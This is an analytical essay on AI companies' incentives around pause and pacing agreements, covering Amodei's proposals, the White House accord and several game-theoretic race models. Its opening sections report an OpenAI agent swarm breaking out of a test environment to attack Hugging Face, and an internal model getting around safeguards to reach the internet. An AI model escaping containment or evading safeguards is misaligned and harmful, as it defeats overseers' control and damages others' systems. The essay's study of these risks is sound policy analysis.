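# What AI companies want from a pause agreement: racing, predictable rules and divided business coalitions

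## What a pause agreement would ask of AI companies

Under a pause agreement, frontier developers would halt some or all of their work on the most capable AI models, either for a fixed period or until they meet a condition such as passing a safety test. No such agreement exists as of December 2026. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The main ones in the United States are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and several Chinese companies are some months behind. All of them compete for customers, engineers and capital, and part of the reward goes to whoever reaches a new capability first. Even so, the heads of some of these companies have publicly called for slower development. Observers disagree about whether they mean it and whether their investors would accept a slowdown, partly because people have different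 limits in mind when they talk about a pause.

### What the limit covers, and whom

A pause stops capability work, while pacing lets it continue but slows the rate at which models gain capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), used the word to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to align them (make them behave as people intend) and secure them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. A pause can also be conditional. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and pause when a model fails. Under a scheme like that, a company whose models keep passing might never have to pause.

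The effect of a limit also depends on whether it covers a model's development or its release. A company trains a model, uses it in-house (increasingly for research on the next model) and then perhaps sells access to it. A limit on release reduces the company's sales but still lets it use the model for its own research. A limit on development, whether on training or on the use of new models in research, delays the next model. Release limits also miss some of the danger, because they don't cover models that a company keeps in-house. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, recounted from OpenAI's own disclosures that the model that led the attack was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release.

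A voluntary pledge binds only the company that makes it, for as long as the company chooses to keep it, while a universal rule binds every frontier developer in a jurisdiction, or in all the relevant ones, on the same terms. Amodei compares the outside evaluators he has invited into Anthropic to the supervisors whom bank regulators station inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. That seems right. As Vonk pointed out, Anthropic picks its evaluators and writes their contract. It may also redact sensitive material from what they publish, although it may not remove findings just because they are unflattering.

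### Four outcomes a company can rank

Take one company and treat its rivals as a single group. Each side either races, which means developing as fast as its resources allow because it expects the other side to do the same, or slows down. That leaves four outcomes:

- **Free run:** the company races while the others slow.
- **Joint slowdown:** everyone slows.
- **Open race:** everyone races.
- **Lone restraint:** the company slows while the others race.

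Saying that a company "prefers" an outcome means that its executives and board would choose it. If they rank pausing alone last, their ranking of the other three outcomes determines what kind of problem they face.

| Ranking, best to worst | Name | With no rule, the company | Would it want a universal rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free run, joint slowdown, open race, lone restraint | Prisoner's dilemma | races whatever the others do | Yes, if someone enforces it |
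| Joint slowdown, free run, open race, lone restraint | Coordination problem | slows if it is confident enough that the others will | Yes, and reassurance may be enough |
| Free run, open race, joint slowdown, lone restraint | Deadlock | races whatever the others do | No |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company ranks four outcomes from 4 points (best) to 1 (worst). If the others slow, it gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the others race, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing scores higher either way, so every company with this ranking races and gets 2, although each would have got 3 if all had slowed. Promises to slow do not fix this, because a company still gains by breaking its promise. A penalty can fix it if a company that races while the others slow ends up with less than 3.

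A company might instead prefer a joint slowdown to racing ahead alone if it thought that racing alone still carried a serious chance of a catastrophe in which it would share. If the others slow, slowing now scores 4 and racing scores 3, so no company wants to cheat on a joint slowdown once it is under way. But an open race is also stable, because a company that slows by itself drops from 2 to 1. Each company's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to do. If *p* is the probability that the others slow, slowing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing is better when *p* is above one half. If slowing alone is ruinous and scores −5, *p* must be above seven-eighths. A coordination problem can therefore produce the same race as a prisoner's dilemma, even among companies that would all prefer to stop.

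In Deadlock, a company prefers an open race to a joint slowdown, so reassurance about its rivals will not persuade it to slow down. A company may have this preference if it expects to win the race or thinks the danger is small. There is no reason to assume that all frontier developers rank these outcomes the same way.

Under a universal rule that works, no company can race while its rivals hold back (free run) or hold back while they race (lone restraint). A company should then want the rule if it prefers a joint slowdown to an open race. But the rule has to cover all the companies that matter. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year. An American rule that delays them by three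 months could therefore feel like a joint slowdown to the companies under it, while a three-year delay with no Chinese counterpart would look to them much more like lone restraint. A company could support the short delay and oppose the long one without changing how it ranks these outcomes.

### Stated and revealed preference

A company's stated preference is what its executives say they want, and its revealed preference is what its spending, lobbying and conduct show that it wants. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938 to describe what shoppers' purchases reveal about their tastes. Shoppers choose what they get, but what a frontier AI developer gets also depends on its rivals' choices.

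This means that racing does not show whether a company would welcome a rule. All three rankings in the table can lead to racing when no rule exists, including the two under which the company would welcome one. Karpf remarked that Amodei, for all his alarm, was not alarmed enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. The criticism is fair, but it shows only that Anthropic would not delay its listing on its own, not that it would oppose a limit that also held back OpenAI and Google.

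Statements are weak evidence too, because an executive whose company is in deadlock, meaning it prefers racing to a joint slowdown, can safely praise a slowdown as long as nobody is about to impose one. Conduct is more informative when a binding rule is on offer, because the company can no longer claim it would be slowing down alone. Even then, a company may object to the rule's drafting rather than its principle. None of this evidence shows whether support for a joint slowdown comes from fear of catastrophe or commercial interest, since the same people can have both motives.

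### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Nothing in the letter compelled companies to comply. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so a pause would have given researchers little to study. He thinks today's models are different, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

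The next call came from employees of frontier developers, 1,171 of whom signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July 2026. A later copy has 1,386 names. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. This was a smaller request than the 2023 letter's. The tools would provide a means to slow down later, but the statement did not bind the signatories or their employers.

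The signatories' reasoning closely matches the four outcomes. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, which means that slowing down alone ranks below an open race. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that no individual actor is willing to stop by itself. This holds in all three rankings in the table. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a reason that fits a coordination problem better: signing helps to establish common knowledge that the industry may need ways to coordinate. Common knowledge can persuade a company that would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, it changes nothing until someone builds an enforcement mechanism. Schulman also wanted the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government got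 involved.

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 turned the idea into a plan. He gave two reasons for the timing. Since roughly that summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And he feared that a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident, if more capable and no better aligned, could within six to twelve months take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The plan has three steps, and they differ a good deal in whom they would bind:

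1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This would bind the Western companies, but parts of it need government help because of competition law.
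3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, China above all. The parties here would be states.

Only the commitment to evaluators took effect, and it makes a later limit on speed checkable but does not itself impose one. Amodei argues that the coordinated part would give developers time while letting them keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead. He is describing a joint slowdown in which everyone keeps their relative position. Rival executives were mostly favourable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were among those in favour.

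Two and a half weeks later, on 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control over frontier models that the companies agreed to. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

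The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on the pace of AI development. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Because the accord doesn't restrict pace, a company with any of the three rankings could sign it comfortably, and we can infer very little from a signature about whether the company wants to slow down.

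On 30 November, Amodei (2026) followed his earlier plan with an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It has five principles and would cover companies at or near the frontier. First, developers would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Second, government agencies, or third parties they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release or internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Third, embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Fourth, companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Fifth, the law would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. In September Amodei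 had also floated a cap on the computing power used for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, as Parekh (2026) explained in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

This rule is universal within one country and covers development as well as release. Parekh called the combination of thresholds and blocking powers close to a licence to train. Amodei wants the federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can add to, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him on both points with approval. But Amodei does not want a pause. He thinks stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build the technology first, its benefits are large, and he believes it can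 be made safe. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Alongside the outline, Amodei announced steps that Anthropic would take by itself. It delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research, a much shorter wait than the one he proposes for the law, as Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier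 models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei described these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, and they do not bind other companies.

The next day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the training delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei had called six weeks substantial, given how close together the American companies are. Both can be right, because six weeks may matter to Anthropic's place in the market but hardly affect when dangerous capabilities arrive, since its researchers keep working in the meantime.

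The waiting periods have a larger effect in the group's model. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid acceleration, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. A legal requirement to wait 60 to 90 days for every improvement to an AI model from January 2027 would delay it by about two months, and would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and the group built the model itself. Lifland welcomed the waiting periods but thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, the group would want development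 to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

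## Why one company's restraint does not slow the others

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has slowed down on its own. Sam Altman said the July attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In September OpenAI delayed the training of its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that both companies acknowledge such delays put them at some disadvantage against competitors. How much the delays improve safety depends largely on what rivals do in the meantime, and researchers have been modelling that relationship since at least 2013.

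### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety precautions between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team whose capability minus its safety level is highest. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone.

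A team that cuts its precautions is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. When no team knows how capable anyone is, these effects balance at a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, *μ* is the range over which their capabilities vary, and *e* is enmity, which runs from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). With *μ* and *e* both at 1, the safety level is one half for two teams and one fifth for five, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent and 80 percent respectively. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the chances rise to 67 and 83 percent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions further.

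Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that teams should merge where possible and build trust. But their model doesn't include time, so it can't be used to estimate the value of a month's delay or the length of a race.

### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models timing during what Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calls the takeoff period. This period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

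Each company divides its computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months whatever the company does. Quadrupling the computing power used for capability research only doubles the speed of progress. But better models help with the research, so by the end of the period the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast. At full speed, a company puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety, and takeoff lasts 18 months. The first half of the capability gain takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

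Gan measures the danger from using a model of a given capability, and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet, as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs. Safety knowledge reduces this hazard, and a year of safety research at the full-speed share cuts it at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. The cumulative hazard *H* is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). The baseline sets that probability at 75 percent for a full-speed takeoff, which makes *H* about 1.39.

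Slowing down therefore means that developers know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but also that they spend longer at each dangerous level. The value of a month, *V*, is the net reduction in cumulative hazard, *H*, from one more month of delay. At full speed, the extra knowledge lowers *H* by 0.108 a month and the longer exposure raises it by 0.026, so *V* is about 0.083 after rounding. That reduction would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to roughly 73 percent. At slower speeds there is less hazard left to remove, so in the baseline *V* falls as companies do less research.

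### When a racing company stops accelerating

If no catastrophe happens, each company keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a commercial prize for leading the market. The prize is a share *π* of everything at stake, and Gan sets *π* at one half. A catastrophe caused by any company destroys the prize and every company's business.

Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it, since customers can switch to a later model. The strength of this effect is *κ*. At the baseline value of 0.075, a one-month lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5.

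Now let one of *N* evenly matched companies do slightly more research, enough to arrive a month earlier.

1. **The cost.** The company's own models account for one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so cumulative hazard rises by *V*/*N*.
2. **The gain from time.** The company receives its payoff a month sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate *r*, or 0.25 percent.
3. **The gain from the contest.** With three companies, its chance of winning the prize rises from 33.3 to about 35 percent. Its expected payoff goes up by *κπ*(1 − 1/*N*), or 2.5 percent.

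The company keeps accelerating as long as the gains exceed the cost. It stops where *V*/*N* = *r* + *κπ*(1 − 1/*N*), and multiplying both sides by *N* gives

*V* = *N*[*r* + *κπ*(1 − 1/*N*)].

Gan's first proposition gives the same condition in the form *V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. In the baseline, where *N* = 3, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.0025 + 2 × 0.075 × 0.5 = 0.0825, or about 8.3 percent a month. A racing company will accept another month of delay only if that month removes at least that much hazard.

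Under a universal rule, which Gan calls a common rule, all the companies finish together, so none gains on the others and the full hazard counts against the benefit of finishing sooner. As a group, the companies would accept another month of delay whenever *V* is at least *r*, or 0.25 percent. The threshold for a racing company is 33 times as high.

Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the 8.3 percent. Another 0.5 points come from the hazard externality, which arises because a company that speeds up puts all three companies' businesses at risk but counts only the risk to its own. The contest accounts for the other 7.5 points. One company's gains in the contest are its rivals' losses, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from this part of its speed.

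### Racing against a universal rule

With these numbers, three racing companies get through takeoff in 18 months, compared with 69 months under the universal rule that maximizes their joint payoff. Gan also calculates what would happen if only one of the two forces applied.

| Situation | Hurdle for a month of delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
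| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Universal rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The contest's share of the excess risk from racing depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the universal rule, or 91 percent of the gap. If the hazard externality is removed first, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 percent of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65 percent. The results differ so much because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives every private gain from speed, including the gain in the contest, three times as much weight relative to the danger. It would therefore be wrong to say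 that the contest causes 91 percent of the excess risk.

A research share of 0.06 percent is effectively a pause, and no government has proposed maintaining one for years while foreign rivals continue. Gan also calculates the best rule that delays arrival by no more than 12 months. Under that rule, companies put 7.7 percent of their computing power into capability research, takeoff lasts 30 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent. This is closer to what advocates have proposed. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, independent auditors verify the figures, and a common cap then limit the share for capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an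 AI takeover, and would use it to prepare something more durable.

### What one company can achieve by slowing down

If one of Gan's three companies cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent and the other two remain free to choose their own levels, they cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it bound all three. A milder limit on one company achieves a similar share. If one company cuts to 10 percent, its rivals settle at 46 percent and the probability of catastrophe is 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three did the same.

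The rivals slow down slightly because each now has roughly an even chance of winning the prize, so a further lead adds proportionally less to a payoff that has already grown. But with three evenly matched companies, a small act of restraint by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times *B*, and makes them speed up if it is worth less. In the baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times *B*.

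The companies in Gan's model face a prisoner's dilemma, so a voluntary pledge would not hold. Putting the baseline numbers into the model's payoff formula gives a company about 2.2 times *B* if it races while the others go slow, 1.6 times if all three go slow, 0.5 times if all race, and 0.4 times if it goes slow alone.

In Gan's model, devoting more computing power to safety reduces risk far less if companies keep racing. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the companies put all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. Adding a universal rule on pace would lower it to 4.1 percent. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the safety audits in the White House accord.

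The hurdle and the risk also depend on the number of companies. With two, the hurdle drops to 5 percent a month and the risk to 53 percent. With four, the hurdle is 10.6 percent, companies put everything but their safety share into research, and the risk reaches 81 percent. These figures assume that adding a company doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given speed. If each new company adds its own hazard, companies may race less hard as their number grows, but total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one company to five. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams usually add danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal.

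### Why open publication would end the race

The companies in Gan's model would slow to the universal rule's pace, without anyone limiting their research, if they all published their capability findings immediately and in full. They would then all work from the same frontier. Extra research by one company would bring everyone's arrival forward equally, so no company could get ahead and the contest would disappear.

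The hazard externality also disappears, because one company's research now provides one *N*th of the industry's progress and one *N*th of its hazard. The company therefore weighs progress against hazard in the same proportion as the industry would, and stops at *V* = *r*.

In practice, companies publish late and keep their best findings private, and each month of secrecy restores part of the head start. The model also leaves out the possibility that foreign competitors could read whatever was published. An open-weight release would not be enough, because rivals would get a finished AI system without necessarily learning how the company made it.

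The mechanism could still be useful on a smaller scale. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps eventually 25 percent, on safety research. They would have to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. Auditors would not have to decide which experiments were really about safety, because a company that used this share for capability research would be using its own computing power to help its competitors.

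### How much rests on assumed numbers

The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies all come from that same proposal by the AI Futures Project, which gave them "for the sake of example" and stressed how uncertain it was. Gan works out how fast safety research reduces the risk from another estimate in the proposal, that regulation based on safety cases could cut the risk to 40 percent. Gan assumed the size of the prize, the discount rate, the growth in computing power and the mix of hazards.

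Nobody has measured *κ*. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, then chose the *κ* that produces this result. Discounting and the hazard externality justify a hurdle of 0.75 percent a month, the assumed behaviour implies 8.3 percent, and Gan attributes the whole difference to the contest. Anything else that makes executives race, such as a belief that the danger is small, would therefore appear in the model as part of the contest. I trust the direction of the result much more than the figures of 91 percent and 65 percent.

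The results depend heavily on the assumed level of danger. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 percent risk, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month. The contest then accounts for 69 percent of the gap when it is removed first and 20 percent when it is removed second, an average of 44. Below a risk of about 11.8 percent, the calibration fails because discounting and the hazard externality alone would push companies past the assumed 50 percent. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 percent, although the model's figure should be higher because it assumes a full-speed takeoff.

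At a risk of 5 percent, a month of delay at full speed is worth 0.31 percent, just above the 0.25 percent at which even a universal rule stops slowing anyone down. In this model, an executive who thinks the risk is slightly below 5 percent has no reason to want a joint slowdown, so companies can deadlock without anyone acting in bad faith.

The calibration also fails when takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. A nine-month takeoff puts the same danger into half the time, so each extra month of exposure adds much more risk. A company whose rivals spend 50 percent on research would then do better by either nearly stopping research or doing as much as it can. If *κ* instead keeps its baseline value, all three companies do as much research as they can, so they still have an incentive to race even though the calibration fails. A takeoff shorter than 13 months is plausible, since the median forecasts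 Gan cites range from nine to 18 months. The calibration also fails if a pause leaves the risk above about 49 percent, or if the hazard comes almost entirely from having models in use.

The companies in Gan's model also choose one research share and keep it for the whole period. Unlike the two firms in a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, they cannot watch one another and respond. They earn nothing from customers during takeoff, whereas a real company that cut its research could sell the computing power it freed. Gan's model therefore probably overstates how much a company loses by holding back.

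### Racing towards an expected loss

Gan's companies slow down somewhat when the danger grows, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a race in which the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. Tan models two states close to deploying artificial general intelligence, but argues that the result also holds for more players, including private ones.

In a race between two sides, suppose the prize is worth 60, deployment costs 10, and the AI has an even chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, the resulting catastrophe loses each side 100. The side that deploys expects half of 60, minus half of 100, minus 10, which comes to −30. If it lets its rival deploy, it gets none of the prize and still faces the same chance of catastrophe, so it expects −50. It therefore deploys, because it expects to lose less that way.

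With these numbers, deploying beats following once the prize exceeds 20, but the expected payoff is positive only above 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region". If the loss from a catastrophe were 200 instead of 100, the lower limit would stay at 20, because the leader and the follower face the same expected loss from catastrophe, but the upper limit would rise to 220.

This depends heavily on what waiting is assumed to achieve. Tan assumes that if one side holds back, the other deploys at the same level of safety. If both could hold back, waiting would be worth 0 instead of −50, and the danger would affect the decision again. Tan discusses a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint can be stable once the cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their players choose before a race begins, while in Tan's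 model the race is already under way. For companies that are still training models, Gan's assumption seems more realistic to me, because each developer adds danger and reduces it by slowing down. Tan's assumption fits better at the very end, when a rival is about to deploy regardless.

Tan doubts voluntary pauses because they leave these payoffs as they were. A company that has promised to wait still prefers leading to following. Tan would change the payoffs in two ways:

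- **A deposit** that a developer forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. Because only the leader can lose it, it doesn't cancel out. Full deterrence would take a deposit of twice what the catastrophe costs each side, which Tan admits nobody could post against global ruin, but a smaller one still helps.
- **A share of the prize for the loser.** In the example, a share of about 45 percent raises the point at which a side deploys from 20 to 220, the level at which deployment benefits the two sides taken together.

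Tan also expects little from "warning shots", accidents that fall short of catastrophe, unless they lead to measures like these. OpenAI's pauses in July and September show that an accident can slow the company that had it, but not that it slows the others.

Concern about safety can even make the race worse. Suppose a player in the example thinks its own AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent. Its expected loss from letting the rival deploy is then 60 instead of 50, so it will deploy for a prize of any value. Tan attributes this kind of reasoning to Amodei, Altman and Musk.

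### Leading by example

Amodei writes that by "Race to the Top" he means adopting responsible practices and letting competition spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can copy published safety techniques, and good practices attract staff. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

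None of this is in Gan's model, where one company's restraint affects the others only through their odds of winning the prize. Amodei may well be right about safety practices. Five other companies agreed to outside audits within weeks of Anthropic's commitment, although the White House helped bring that about. A slowdown is harder to spread this way. A company can copy a rival's safety technique and stay in the race, but it loses time if it copies a delay. Amodei concedes that his approach works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

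Anthropic's restraint in November went beyond the training delay. The company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, as RogerDearnaley pointed out in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Later on the day of the announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay. Lotz reports that it called for shared safety standards and for evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become.

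## When profit-seeking companies would slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would back a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and try to explain why coordination is so hard. In September they published a second model, about whether companies that care only about profit could keep to a safe pace without government involvement. Unlike Gan's companies, those in these models can respond to each other, which can sustain a slowdown that would otherwise collapse.

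### Two companies and a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each develop at any speed between 0 (a full pause) and 1 (as fast as possible) and change that speed at any moment. A company's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so one unit of time at full speed adds 1. The more capable company sets the frontier.

A safety threshold rises along the same scale at a steady rate *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do. It represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. While the frontier is above it, a disaster can strike at any time with hazard rate *λ*, even if both companies have stopped. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

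Until a disaster happens, a company with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate

exp(*αA* − *βB*).

Here *α* is how strongly a company's own progress raises its profit, and *β* is how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both companies earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing, and the companies discount future profit at a rate *r*, which is larger than *α* − *β*.

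A company that follows the racing strategy always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a company's speed depends on where the companies stand. If they are level and on the threshold, both advance at speed *g*, so they never cross it. If they are level and slightly above it, both pause until safety catches up, but if they are too far above it, they race. If one company is behind, it develops at full speed until it draws level. Meanwhile, the leader does whatever is most profitable, which may mean waiting.

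### What pacing and racing are worth

Suppose the companies are level and on the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant *λ*. If both pace, their profits grow at the rate *g*(*α* − *β*) with no danger. As a multiple of the profit rate at the start, the discounted total is

1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).

If both race, profits grow at the faster rate *α* − *β*, but a disaster may come first. The hazard then works like an addition to the discount rate, and the total is

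1 / (*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the first denominator is no larger than the second. The discount rate cancels, which leaves

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the companies give up by moving together at speed *g* instead of speed 1. They are better off pacing when the hazard is at least that large.

With the illustrative values *α* = 0.6, *β* = 0.4, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.5, pacing gives up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 in growth, so the cut-off for *λ* is 0.1. Pacing is worth 2.5. Racing is worth more than that (2.86) if *λ* is 0.05, which is below the cut-off, and less (2.22) if *λ* is 0.15, which is above it.

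At a hazard of 0.05, both companies prefer to race, even though the race is certain to end in disaster eventually, after 20 units of time on average. They discount the future so heavily that profits that far off hardly count, and they ignore everyone else's losses. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies that took some of those losses into account would find it easier to keep to a safe pace.

### Why a better joint outcome is not enough

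At a hazard of 0.15 both companies do better by pacing, but each would still like to race while the other paces. Suppose for a moment that each has to choose one of the two speeds, *g* or 1, and keep it forever. The profit function then gives the following values for the four outcomes a company can rank:

| Hazard *λ* | Free run | Joint slowdown | Open race | Lone restraint | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
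| 0.05 | 6.67 | 2.50 | 2.86 | 1.54 | Deadlock |
| 0.15 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 2.22 | 1.33 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.35 | 2.22 | 2.50 | 1.54 | 1.05 | Coordination problem |

Slowing down alone is so bad for a company because it falls behind without becoming any safer. Its rival keeps advancing the frontier, so the company faces the same hazard as if both had raced.

The same two companies can therefore face any of the three problems, depending on how dangerous the technology is. Deadlock ends at a hazard of 0.1, where pacing together becomes better than racing together. The prisoner's dilemma ends at (1 − *g*)*α*, or 0.3, which is the extra profit growth a company gets by breaking away from a rival that keeps pacing. Above that hazard, breaking away leaves the company worse off even if the rival never reacts.

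A company has no reason to speed up at a hazard of 0.15 if its rival would immediately do the same. It would get 2.22 from the open race, instead of 4 from a free run, while pacing would have given it 2.5. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, for hazards up to (1 − *g*)*α*, a threat to race forever after any departure from pacing can sustain permanent pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing. The rival's response acts as a penalty, so no outside authority has to impose one.

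But racing can sustain itself too. A company that expects its rival to race regardless gets 2.22 by racing and only 1.33 by slowing for good. Both patterns are equilibria, meaning that neither company can gain by changing only its own strategy. Which one the companies end up in depends on what they expect of each other. If strategies depend only on the companies' current capabilities and the safety threshold, there are three regions:

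- **Low hazard (below 0.1 in the example):** racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps level companies pacing forever.
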